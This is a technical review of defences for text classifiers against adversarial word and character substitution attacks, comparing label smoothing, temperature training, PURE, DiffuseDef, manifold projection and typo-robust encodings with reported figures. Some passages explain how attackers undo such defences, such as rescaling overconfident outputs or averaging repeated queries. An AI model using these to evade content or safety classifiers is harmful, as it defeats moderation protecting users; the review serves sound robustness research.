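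This is one reason why modern classifiers are often badly calibrated, meaning their confidence does not match how often they are right. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the texts it classifies with 80% confidence. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier evidence that models are overconfident on texts that are easy to attack. Confident errors are also harder to catch, because a system that sends a moderator only the texts it is unsure about will miss them.

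### Softening the labels

In ordinary training, the target is 100% for the correct label and 0% for the others. Label smoothing moves a share α of the target away from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all K labels:

y_smooth = (1 − α) · y + α / K

AG News has four topics. With α = 0.45, the target for a business story is 66.25% for "business" and 11.25% for each other topic. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these targets, which happens when the correct topic's logit is about 1.77 above each of the others. A wider gap now raises the loss.

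Adversarial label smoothing gives the whole share α to the label to which the model currently assigns the lowest probability. If that is "sports", the target becomes 55% "business" and 45% "sports". Despite its name, this variant does not train on attacked texts. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* describes it as label smoothing during adversarial training, which doesn't match Yang and colleagues' definition.

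Standard smoothing was tested on BERT against three word substitution attacks. TextFooler and BAE only query the model, while SemAttack is a white-box attack that searches the model's internal word vectors. The success rate here is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack made the model misclassify.

| Dataset | TextFooler, α = 0 → 0.45 | BAE, α = 0 → 0.45 | SemAttack, α = 0 → 0.45 |
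|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (review sentences) | 96.38% → 88.92% | 57.11% → 53.42% | 86.41% → 54.05% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 99.32% → 92.90% | 55.35% → 45.14% | 93.55% → 36.17% |
| AG News (topics) | 88.26% → 77.47% | 74.83% → 62.82% | 52.65% → 30.49% |
| SNLI (inference) | 96.50% → 96.15% | 74.95% → 74.82% | 99.11% → 91.94% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. The adversarial variant did about as well on AG News, where TextFooler succeeded 77.74% of the time, but it did not change TextFooler's success rate on SNLI. Smoothing did not always help. With ALBERT, another relative of BERT, it raised BAE's success rate on SST-2 from 60.15% to 65.02%.

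Smoothing also made the model less confident in its errors. On SST-2, its average confidence on TextFooler's successful adversarial texts fell from 78.43% to 63.62%. That alone does not make the errors easier to spot, because smoothing also lowers confidence in correct answers.

The improvement was much larger against SemAttack than against the attacks that only query the model. Success rates alone don't show whether smoothing made the model harder to fool or made the gradients less useful to SemAttack's search.

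### Keeping the loss above a floor

Flooding, a method that Ishida and colleagues published in 2020, stops training from driving the loss towards zero. The developer chooses a flood level b and replaces the average loss J of a batch of texts with

J̃ = |J − b| + b.

Suppose b is 0.1. When J is 0.3, J̃ is also 0.3 and training proceeds as usual. When J falls to 0.04, J̃ is 0.16, and training can lower J̃ only by raising J. The loss therefore hovers around 0.1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 90% for the correct label. *Flooding-X* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to make BERT more resistant to attacks.

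Flooding controls confidence only loosely, because it limits the average loss of a batch rather than the loss on each text. A batch of 100 texts can average 0.1 when one text has a loss of 10 and the other 99 have almost none, so the model can remain extremely confident on nearly all of them. Wang and Lin found small and inconsistent gains, and suggest that the method fails because it treats every text alike.

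### Dividing the logits during training

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

P(c; T) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

With T = 10, logits of 4 and 0 become 0.4 and 0, and the confidence falls from 98.2% to 59.9%. With T = 0.1, the original logits become 40 and 0, and the confidence is practically 100%. The larger logit stays larger in both cases, so the predicted label does not change.

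Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, proposed training with a high temperature as a defence. The logits are divided by the temperature, so the model has to learn larger ones to compensate. To reach 98.2% confidence at T = 10, for example, it needs logits such as 40 and 0. If the developer stops dividing by 10 after training, the same logits give almost 100% confidence. A method that softens the probabilities during training can therefore produce a model that is more confident in use than an ordinary one.

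Raina and colleagues suggest that the wider gap between logits makes it harder for an attack to change the predicted label. However, high-temperature training helps only if the gap grows by a larger factor than the effect of the edits. Multiplying the weights and biases of a model's last layer by 10, for example, makes the gap ten times wider, but every edit to the text also shifts the logits ten times as far. The researchers leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

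Wang and Lin call this method TTSO and proposed a variant, TTSO++, that adjusts the temperature for each text:

T = T_base + α · H(p)

Here H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when the model is least certain. The base temperature is 10, and α is now a weight, set to 0.5. Wang and Lin describe the rule inconsistently. When they introduce the method, they write that high entropy calls for a lower temperature, to sharpen the probabilities, but in their discussion they write that it leads to a higher one. The formula matches the discussion, since it raises the temperature when the model is uncertain.

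The adjustment is small in either case. With two labels, entropy cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69), so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. This narrow range does not obviously explain why TTSO++ did slightly but consistently better than a fixed temperature of 10 in Wang and Lin's classification tests.

### How extreme confidence misleads an attack

Suppose TextFooler is ranking the words of a negative review and deletes "dull", which narrows the gap between the two logits from 4 to 3. The model's confidence falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, so the attacker learns that the word matters.

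If all logits were ten times larger, the same deletion would narrow the gap from 40 to 30. Confidence would be within a trillionth of 100% before and after the deletion, and common 32-bit arithmetic would round both values to exactly 1, so "dull" would get an importance score of zero. Yet replacing it and a few other words might still change the answer. Dividing the logits by a huge number causes a similar problem, because every two-label prediction then has a confidence close to 50%.

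Raina and colleagues call the result an illusion of robustness. They demonstrated it by taking an ordinary classifier built on DeBERTa, another encoder model, and scaling up its logits after training. On the MR review sentences, which they call Rotten Tomatoes, this raised average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%. Both versions give the same label to every text, so any text that fools one also fools the other. But accuracy under TextFooler was 17.82% for the original and 54.35% for the overconfident version. On AG News, the same change raised accuracy under attack from 31.63% to 84.79%.

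TextFooler's word rankings for the two versions had an average rank correlation of only 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In exact arithmetic, scaling the logits cannot change TextFooler's ranking in a two-label task, so rounding probably explains much of the difference.

An attacker can restore the lost signal as follows:

1. The attacker collects the model's logits for a set of unmodified texts with known labels.
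2. A program finds the temperature T_a that minimises the sum of −log P(correct label; T_a) over these texts.
3. The attacker runs TextFooler or another attack on probabilities computed with T_a.
4. The attacker submits the resulting texts to the original model. Rescaling does not change any label, so they fool that model too.

This calibration worked well against overconfident models but not against underconfident ones. For those, Raina and colleagues searched for the temperature at which a trial attack, the character-editing DeepWordBug, did the most damage. In one underconfident model, accuracy under DeepWordBug was 32.18% without rescaling, 31.52% after calibration and 21.98% after the search, compared with 20.11% for the original model.

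The attacker needs the logits or very precise probabilities. At temperature 1, the difference between log P(a) and log P(b) equals the difference between the two logits, so an attacker can calculate the logit difference if a service returns full-precision probabilities. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals would block this calculation.

### Overconfidence by accident

Training can also produce extreme confidence unintentionally. Raina and colleagues noticed this in DDi-AT, a 2023 adversarial training method that had done well on images. DDi-AT divides the parameter gradient by its length at every update. Gradients normally shrink as the loss approaches zero, but this division plausibly keeps the updates large, so the logits continue to grow. When they replaced this step with ordinary gradient clipping, which shortens only very long gradients, average confidence fell from 99.97% to 97.16%.

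Adding the same normalisation to PGD had a similar effect. The table shows accuracy under attack on the MR sentences before and after calibration. Clean accuracy was between 87.9% and 89.0% for all five models.

| Model | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.82% → 17.80% | 20.42% → 20.46% | 20.11% → 20.05% |
| Ordinary training, logits scaled up afterwards | 54.35% → 17.82% | 59.29% → 20.45% | 65.60% → 21.64% |
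| DDi-AT | 56.54% → 18.36% | 61.07% → 23.08% | 66.73% → 22.89% |
| PGD with normalisation | 58.02% → 17.73% | 64.45% → 25.20% | 67.02% → 25.74% |
| PGD without normalisation | 19.92% → 19.90% | 26.70% → 26.74% | 26.05% → 26.10% |

Calibration removed nearly all of DDi-AT's advantage, but some of that advantage can be real with other settings. When DDi-AT used five search steps instead of three, its accuracy under the PWWS attack was still 31.08% after calibration.

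PGD, FreeLB and ASCC without normalisation hardly changed under calibration. Their modest gains in this experiment therefore do not come from extreme confidence.

Testing DDi-AT on texts prepared against the ordinary model would have missed the problem. DDi-AT's accuracy was 52.47% on such texts generated with TextFooler, but 18.36% when the attacker rescaled DDi-AT's outputs and ran a new search.

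### What remains of the gains from high-temperature training

Raina and colleagues tested their own defence the same way. A DeBERTa model trained on the MR sentences at T = 200 had 56.62% accuracy under TextFooler before calibration and 26.83% after it. The comparable model trained at T = 1 had 18.79% accuracy after calibration, so calibration reduced the apparent gain from about 38 percentage points to 8. The gain after calibration was about 10 points for PWWS and 14 for DeepWordBug, while clean accuracy fell by 1 point. Results varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.57 points for TextFooler.

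The benefit also depended on the dataset. The following figures show DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler after calibration, for the temperatures that the researchers tested on each dataset:

| Dataset | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (review sentences) | 18.79% | 23.23% | 23.14% | 24.82% |
| Emotion (tweets) | 6.53% | – | 6.42% | 7.55% |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 5.43% | 9.17% | – | 9.04% |
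| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 20.71% | 18.92% | 20.17% | 22.96% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 38.83% | 43.92% | – | 35.63% |
| AG News (topics) | 29.46% | – | 23.50% | – |

A high temperature made the AG News model easier to fool, but with only 10,000 training examples from the same dataset, T = 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 32.33% to 38.33%. Raina and colleagues could not explain the difference. On the tweets, T = 200 brought a larger gain, to 11.82%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.72% to 85.67%. A developer would therefore have to tune the temperature for each dataset and calibrate the model before every attack used for tuning.

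High-temperature training can also supplement adversarial training. On the MR sentences, adding T = 200 to FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler from 19.51% to 25.17% after calibration. But for a model trained on texts generated by DeepWordBug, it slightly lowered accuracy under that attack, from 37.43% to 36.40%.

Wang and Lin report much larger gains. For DeBERTa on the MR sentences, training at T = 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 9.94% to 47.84%, while Raina and colleagues found a gain of only about 4 points at the same temperature after calibration. The two studies trained their models differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the larger gain is illusory. Wang and Lin say that TTSO and TTSO++ counteract the illusion of robustness, but in their main comparison they do not rescale the outputs before the attacks.

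*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* reports that high training temperatures made image classifiers much more robust to gradient-based attacks. Extreme confidence can disrupt such attacks, so this result leaves the same question open.

### Attacks that need only the label

Decision-based attacks provide another check, because they use only the predicted label and ignore the probabilities. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of safety classifiers, points out that temperature scaling cannot create or remove a change of label when the decision threshold stays at 50%. Rescaling a finished model's outputs therefore offers no protection against these attacks.

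High-temperature training changes the model's parameters, so it could still help. The gains that remained after calibration suggest a modest benefit on some datasets, but Raina and colleagues did not run a decision-based attack, and Wang and Lin ran only score-based attacks. No one appears to have published a test of TTSO++ after rescaling, or of either temperature method against a decision-based attack.

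Yang and colleagues did not run either check on label smoothing. Smoothing probably hides less from an attacker than extreme overconfidence does. With two labels and α = 0.45, the target confidence is 77.5%, so an attacker can still watch the probability of the correct label fall towards 50%. But smoothing has not been tested against an attack adapted to it, so the lower attack success rates may not hold.

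## Changing the model's internal representations

A changed word can alter the classifier's answer only by altering the numbers its last layer takes as input. Some defences therefore insert a component that transforms these numbers just before they reach the last layer.

### From words to a matrix

An encoder such as BERT starts with a vector of d numbers (768 in BERT-base) for each of a text's n tokens. Each layer updates every vector using the others, so the vector for "bank" depends on whether "river" or "loan" appears nearby. After the last layer, the vectors form a matrix X with one row per token. Pooling turns this matrix into the single vector that the classifier takes as input, either by selecting the row of a special token that BERT places at the start of every text or by averaging the rows.

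When an attacker replaces a word, the row that represents it changes, and the other rows shift too because the model's layers mix them. The attack succeeds when the single vector computed from these rows crosses the boundary between two labels. A defence can try to shrink this shift or reverse it.

### Removing the dominant direction

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, try to shrink the shift with a method called PURE ("purified representation"). For each text, it works as follows:

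1. PURE finds v_1, the direction of length 1 along which the token vectors have the largest total squared length.
2. It removes the part of every token vector that points in this direction: X ← X − (X v_1) v_1ᵀ.
3. A self-attention step without trainable parameters mixes information between the tokens, and PURE averages the resulting vectors.

The developer trains the model in the ordinary way with these steps in place, and needs no attacked texts or synonym lists.

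For example, a text might have two tokens with vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their squared components sum to 9 + 9 = 18 along the first axis and 1 + 1 = 2 along the second, so v_1 is (1, 0). The product X v_1 gives 3 for each token. Subtracting 3 · (1, 0) from both vectors leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1).

Wang and colleagues describe v_1 as the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance. Standard principal component analysis subtracts the average vector first, so in this example v_1 would be the second axis, the only one along which the two tokens differ. PURE's formula skips the subtraction, so here it removes what the tokens have in common.

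Suppose an edit moves the second token from (3, −1) to (2, −1). PURE recalculates v_1 for the edited text, and the two remaining vectors move by 0.28 and 0.20. If an edit of the same size moves the token to (3, −2) instead, they move by 0.68 and 0.40. In this example, the removal dampens an edit along the shared direction much more than an edit across it.

PURE removes the dominant direction because earlier evidence suggests that very frequent words tend to line up with it, so it carries little information about the label. Removing it makes the vectors more isotropic, meaning that they spread more evenly over all directions. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that this leaves fewer weak spots near the boundaries between labels. However, the link to actual attacks is not obvious, because TextFooler does not replace function words, and replacing other words may not shift the text along the dominant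 direction.

The main experiments used BERT-base, complete test sets and the default versions of three attacks. The table shows accuracy without and with PURE:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (review sentences) | 92.09% → 90.88% | 6.32% → 30.37% | 30.37% → 47.17% | 13.78% → 36.02% |
| MR (review sentences) | 85.64% → 85.64% | 5.35% → 25.89% | 24.86% → 40.06% | 13.23% → 31.61% |
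| CR (customer reviews) | 92.28% → 88.82% | 3.99% → 37.23% | 36.70% → 57.98% | 10.64% → 33.51% |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective?) | 97.40% → 96.75% | 25.30% → 67.85% | 63.15% → 80.05% | 41.95% → 73.80% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 84.40% → 82.20% | 2.32% → 17.22% | 3.25% → 16.29% | 4.41% → 18.55% |
| SICK (inference) | 86.93% → 84.32% | 20.81% → 38.67% | 26.42% → 38.50% | 25.11% → 39.58% |

PURE helped in every case, though it usually lowered clean accuracy by one to three points. On two sets of commonsense multiple-choice questions, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 3.68% to 11.62% and from 3.28% to 7.61%. The extra computation is small. On MRPC, training took 1.2 times as long with PURE as without it, and classification took 1.1 times as long.

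The method worked less well on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the only recent generative model in the study. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5.66% to 9.06%, but accuracy under the other two attacks did not improve. Removing the three strongest directions instead of one raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.18%. Removing five added almost nothing more and reduced clean accuracy to 87.64%, compared with 93.47% without PURE. Wang and colleagues suggest that generative models spread the dominant information over several directions, whereas encoders concentrate it in one. They did not test any model with more than a billion parameters. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same removal to Llama-3-8B as part of a system that chooses between several defences.

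### Which part of PURE does the work

If isotropy explains the gains, removing the dominant direction should account for most of them. Wang and colleagues tested the components separately. They also compared two ways of finding v_1, an exact calculation and a faster approximation that multiplies the matrix by a few random vectors. The complete method uses the approximation. The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler:

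| Version | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 6.32% | 2.32% |
| Removal only | 10.27% | 7.83% |
| Self-attention and averaging only | 16.09% | 12.35% |
| Both, exact calculation | 24.49% | 3.86% |
| Both, random approximation | 30.37% | 17.22% |

On both datasets, pooling alone helped more than removal alone. On SST-2, combining them gained about 24 points, well above the 14-point sum of their separate gains, so removal contributes something there that pooling cannot. On MRPC, the combination gained no more than the sum of the separate gains.

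The results of the exact calculation are harder to reconcile with the isotropy explanation. It removes the dominant direction more precisely than the approximation does, yet it protected the model less. On MRPC, it almost eliminated the benefit, and the model was easier to fool than with pooling alone. Clean accuracy on MRPC also fell to 75.77%, so that model may simply have trained badly.

The results are clearer on SST-2. Using more random vectors brings the approximation closer to the exact calculation, but accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.37% with 8 vectors to 27.84% with 16 and 25.70% with 32. The exact calculation gave 24.49%. Accuracy also fell under PWWS, but showed no steady trend under TextBugger. Some of PURE's protection therefore seems to come from randomness. Wang and colleagues speculate that randomness regularises the model during training and makes its behaviour harder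 for an attacker to predict.

The result also depends on a scaling factor in the pooling step. Accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 was 30.37% at the chosen value of 1.5, 23.28% at 1.0 and 20.48% at 2.0. The figures for 1.5 are identical to the main test results, which suggests that the researchers chose the value using the test texts. A developer who tunes it on separate data would probably get a smaller gain.

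### Pulling vectors back towards normal text

Other defences try to reverse the shift that an edit causes. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen and Luu, 2022) builds on the conjecture that natural images occupy only a small, curved region (a manifold) of the space of possible vectors, and that adversarial images tend to leave it. If texts behave the same way, moving each text's vector to the nearest point in the region should undo part of the attack.

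Their method uses a generative network called InfoGAN to learn the region from the vectors of ordinary texts. The network's generator G turns a random vector z and a category c into an artificial text vector. The category matters because text vectors form separate clusters, which a generator fed only with continuous noise cannot reproduce. To classify a text with vector t, the defence proceeds as follows:

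1. A second network estimates the category c_t of the cluster to which t belongs.
2. The program draws several random vectors z and computes G(z, c_t) for each.
3. It keeps the result closest to t and passes that to the classifier in place of t.

Nguyen and Luu tested the conjecture on IMDB film reviews by measuring how far each text's vector lay from the learned region. Texts altered by BERT-Attack lay visibly further away than the originals, but texts with the same share of words replaced by random synonyms did not. The difference therefore comes from the attacker's choice of words. However, the attack was not designed to get around the defence, and earlier work on images had found adversarial examples that stay on the manifold.

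With BERT-base, the defence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 27.9% to 50.0% on AG News, from 2.3% to 44.2% on IMDB and from 10.5% to 40.9% on Yelp. It also helped against PWWS and BERT-Attack on all three datasets, and clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 points. Removing the categories from the generator cut accuracy under BERT-Attack on IMDB from 33.7% to 4.3%, so the method depends heavily on modelling the clusters well. On AG News, BERT-large gained less, from 20.8% to 30.5% under TextFooler, and lost almost two points of clean accuracy. With the defence, classifying 1,000 film reviews took 56.19 seconds instead of 27.21.

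### Adding noise and removing it again

Li, Zhou and colleagues later pursued the same aim in *DiffuseDef* (2024), adapting their method from image diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture in small steps. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffuseDef as the most explicit diffusion-based defence for text.

The developer starts with a trained classifier, preferably an adversarially trained one such as FreeLB++, and freezes its encoder. Let h be the matrix of token vectors that the encoder produces for an ordinary text. Training adds random noise ε to it, in an amount that depends on a step number t:

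h_t = √ᾱ_t · h + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The factor ᾱ_t is just below 1 at the first step and shrinks as t grows, so later steps contain more noise. A small additional network learns to predict ε from h_t and t. Its training uses only ordinary texts with random noise, and no adversarial examples.

At the first step, ᾱ_1 is 0.9999, so the noise has a weight of only 0.01. An entry of 0.50 with a noise value of 1.2 becomes about 0.512. To classify a text, DiffuseDef then does the following:

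1. It makes ten copies of h and adds a different sample of this first-step noise to each.
2. The denoising network predicts the noise in each copy, and the program subtracts a scaled version of the prediction. It repeats this five times.
3. The program averages the ten results and passes the average to the classifier.

In symbols, one denoising step is

h_{t−1} = (1 / √α_t) · (h_t − (1 − α_t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) + σ_t z,

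where ε̂ is the predicted noise, α_t sets the amount of noise for a single step, and ᾱ_t is the product of these factors up to step t. The last term adds a little fresh noise z.

The defence adds one step of noise but removes five, so the denoiser also removes part of the original representation, which may include the attacker's change. In one example, an attack had replaced "Manchester United" with "Manchester Nations", and the classifier moved the story from sports to world news. After three denoising steps, the classifier labelled it sports again. Li and colleagues also converted the denoised vectors back into words, and after five steps the text read "manchester united". Denoising turned several other words into "the", but words that indicated the topic remained.

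The following results are for BERT on AG News, IMDB and the question-answering dataset QNLI:

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Ordinary BERT | 94.4% | 10.2% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| AG News | FreeLB++ | 95.0% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 44.6% |
| AG News | DiffuseDef on FreeLB++ | 94.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| IMDB | Ordinary BERT | 93.3% | 7.7% | 8.3% | 10.5% |
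| IMDB | FreeLB++ | 94.3% | 44.2% | 39.6% | 40.6% |
| IMDB | DiffuseDef on FreeLB++ | 94.4% | 82.1% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| QNLI | Ordinary BERT | 90.8% | 21.5% | 15.5% | 13.3% |
| QNLI | FreeLB++ | 90.3% | 45.6% | 40.2% | 30.5% |
| QNLI | DiffuseDef on FreeLB++ | 90.3% | 66.7% | 65.3% | 64.4% |

Unlike the PURE experiments, these tests capped the share of words an attack could replace, at 30% on AG News, 10% on IMDB and 20% on QNLI. The two studies also share no datasets, so their figures do not show which defence is stronger.

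Even studies with the same caps can report very different accuracies. On AG News, undefended BERT had 10.2% accuracy under TextFooler here, 27.9% in Nguyen and Luu's experiments and 19.1% in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. The gap between the manifold-based defence's 50.0% and DiffuseDef's 84.5% is larger than these differences, but both defences would have to be tested on the same model to establish its size.

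An ablation on AG News separates the contributions of denoising, averaging and the adversarially trained model beneath:

| Version | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ alone | 54.7% | 56.5% | 44.6% |
| With noise and averaging, no denoising | 57.1% | 58.4% | 47.7% |
| With denoising, no averaging | 64.2% | 65.8% | 54.9% |
| With denoising and averaging | 84.5% | 86.0% | 84.6% |
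| Denoising and averaging on ordinary BERT | 80.3% | 80.9% | 80.5% |

Under TextFooler, averaging alone added 2.4 points to FreeLB++, and denoising alone added 9.5. Together they added 29.8, so more than half of the gain appears only when both are used. The small gain from averaging alone is expected, because the initial noise is tiny and averaging ten copies cancels most of it.

Adversarial training adds little to the complete system. By itself, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 10.2% to 54.7%, but with denoising and averaging already in place it added only 4.2 points. A developer could give up those points to save a lot of computation, because adversarial training with FreeLB++ took 10.5 times as long as training ordinary BERT, while training the denoiser took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

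Most of the extra computation happens when the system is in use. Classifying a text of 256 tokens took 267 billion arithmetic operations instead of 46 billion, almost six times as many. With a single denoising step, it took 96 billion. Li and colleagues found that, with averaging, accuracy under attack hardly depended on the number of steps, so a single step may be enough.

### How much of the protection is randomness

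In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) present AdvFooler, a defence that requires no training and adds random noise at every layer each time the model classifies a text. They show that each word's importance score then becomes random, with a spread that grows with the noise. An attack such as TextFooler therefore cannot easily rank the words of a text.

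The effect of such noise alone gives a rough idea of how much obstructing the attack's search can contribute. In Wang and colleagues' tests, AdvFooler raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.32% to 11.56% on SST-2, about a fifth of PURE's gain, and from 5.35% to 14.94% on MR, almost half of PURE's gain.

PURE and DiffuseDef both use random numbers when they classify a text, and the manifold-based defence draws random candidates. Li and colleagues, who developed DiffuseDef, attribute the large number of queries needed to attack it partly to uncertainty in the model's outputs. On AG News, TextFooler used an average of 877 queries per text against DiffuseDef, compared with 426 against FreeLB++.

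An attacker can reduce such noise by submitting the same text repeatedly and averaging the returned probabilities. If the noise is independent between queries, 16 repetitions reduce its typical size to a quarter. None of the experiments described here tested this attack, although DiffuseDef's limit of 50 queries per token, or roughly 2,500 for a typical AG News text, would have allowed some repetition.

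Some evidence suggests that DiffuseDef does more than obstruct the attacker's search. Averaging ten copies makes its outputs less random, yet it raised accuracy under attack by 20 points or more. Denoising and averaging also brought the vectors of attacked texts closer to those of the originals, reducing the average distance from 12.53 to 10.66, a fairly small change next to the gain in accuracy.

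DiffuseDef also improved on its base model, FreeLB++, under white-box attacks. Accuracy rose from 19.6% to 59.4% under T-PGD on AG News, and from 3.4% to 28.2% under SemAttack on IMDB. The IMDB result is still far below the 82% to 84% that DiffuseDef achieved on that dataset against attacks that only query the model. These white-box tests are only a partial check, because random noise can disturb the gradients that guide the attacks. An attacker who averaged the gradients over several runs might do more damage.

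Nguyen and Luu tested only word substitution, and the PURE experiments included character edits only as part of TextBugger. None of the three studies tried paraphrased sentences, inserted distracting text, prompt injection or a decision-based attack. None rescaled the outputs as Raina and colleagues did to expose extreme confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about PURE could search for edits that avoid the direction it removes, because the defence would leave such edits largely intact.

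## Correcting, detecting and refusing suspicious inputs

The defences described so far change a classifier's training or its internal computation. A developer can also leave the classifier largely as it is and add a separate check on each input. The system can then correct a suspicious text, flag it or decline to answer.

### Recognising misspelled words

A spellchecker is the obvious defence against typos. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) built a stronger one, a recurrent network that takes in the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. The classifier receives only the predicted words.

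The recogniser represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between. Swapping two inner letters therefore has no effect, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. Other typos change the counts slightly, and the network uses the surrounding words to predict the intended word. Pruthi and colleagues trained it to restore film reviews that they had filled with random typos.

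The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and outputs "unknown" for anything it cannot match. The system then needs a fallback, and the researchers compared three:

- pass the word on unchanged;
- replace it with a neutral word, "a";
- consult a second recogniser with about 78,000 words, trained on a larger collection of reviews.

The second recogniser made the system most accurate at restoring words. It got 6.9% of them wrong in heavily misspelled text, compared with 10.2% for passing words on and 10.6% for the neutral word. Yet the neutral word usually protected the classifier best. The following figures show BERT's accuracy on SST-2 review sentences when the attacker may change one or two characters per sentence:

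| Defence | Clean accuracy | One character | Two characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spellchecker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words passed on | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Pruthi and colleagues explain the neutral word's advantage with a measure called sensitivity. They misspell one word in a sentence in every permitted way, run all the versions through the recogniser and divide the number of distinct outputs by the number of versions. For a classifier like BERT, which treats every spelling differently, sensitivity was 30.3% when the recogniser passed unknown words through, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word. Each distinct output gives the attacker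 another chance to fool the classifier, so a recogniser that always makes the same mistake can be safer than one that makes fewer but more varied mistakes.

Replacing unknown words with a neutral word lowered clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% on 200 sentence pairs from the paraphrase dataset MRPC, because it also erases correctly spelled names that the recogniser doesn't know. Passing unknown words through kept clean accuracy at 89.0% and gave 81.5% under two-character attacks, only one point less than the neutral word.

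Specialised vocabulary causes similar trouble. In a small preprint, *Exploring and Improving Robustness of Multi Task Deep Neural Networks*, Murali (2019) placed a recogniser of the same type before an inference model. Accuracy on SNLI under two-character attacks rose from 49.55% to 86.3%, and most of the remaining errors involved misspelled domain-specific words such as "photosynthesis".

The attacker in Pruthi and colleagues' tests could edit only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and could not change function words. These limits come from research on how people read jumbled words, and they preserved meaning. When people checked 50 attacked reviews that the classifier got wrong, 48 had kept their sentiment. The attacker was also limited to two characters per sentence, which made the defender's task much easier.

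### Giving similar spellings the same code

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) removed that limit and let the attacker make one typo in every word. Each typo can insert, delete or replace a letter or swap two neighbouring letters, but the first and last letters must stay in place. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions under these rules. An attack that searched only a tiny fraction of such versions reduced the average accuracy of BERT with a word recogniser from 78.2% to 35.3% across six tasks.

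Their alternative does not try to recover the original word. It gives words that are easy to confuse the same code, so the classifier cannot react to the difference between them:

1. The program takes 100,000 common English words and links any two that a single typo can turn into the same string. "At" and "aunt" are linked because both can become "aut".
2. It sorts the words into groups, using these links.
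3. It replaces every word in a text with the most frequent word in its group. For a misspelling, it first finds the most frequent word that could have produced it, then uses that word's group. A string that matches nothing becomes a mask symbol.
4. The developer fine-tunes BERT on texts encoded this way.

The safest grouping puts all linked words together, but links form chains. "At" shares the typo "aet" with "abet", and "abet" shares "abot" with "about". "At" and "about" therefore receive the same code, although no typo connects them directly. Jones and colleagues reduce this loss of information by choosing groups that maximise

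Φ = γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab, where

Stab = −Σ ρ(w) · n(w) and Fid = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v_w − μ_w‖².

Here ρ(w) is the frequency of word w, and n(w) is the number of different codes an attacker can reach by misspelling it. Stability (Stab) is highest when every word has only one reachable code. The vector v_w has a 1 in the position for w and zeros elsewhere, and μ_w is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over w's group. Fidelity (Fid) is highest when every word has a group to itself.

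In a two-word vocabulary, merging the words would lower fidelity by 0.5 if they were equally common, but by only 0.18 if one accounted for 90% of the text. The formula therefore favours merging a rare word with a common one, since the classifier will mostly receive the code used for the common word. The program starts with every word in its own group and keeps merging the pair of groups that raises Φ most, until no merger would raise it. The researchers set γ to 0.3 because that value gave the best results on separate SST-2 data.

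After grouping, so few codes remain reachable that a program can usually test them all. In 66% of SST-2 sentences, every permitted combination of typos led to exactly the same encoding. Jones and colleagues could therefore calculate accuracy against the worst possible attack within their limits, while the figures for the other defences only show how they fared against one search. The table gives averages over six tasks from GLUE:

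| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the search attack | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | – |
| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | – |
| Word recogniser and BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Encodings, all linked words grouped | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Encodings, balanced groups | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

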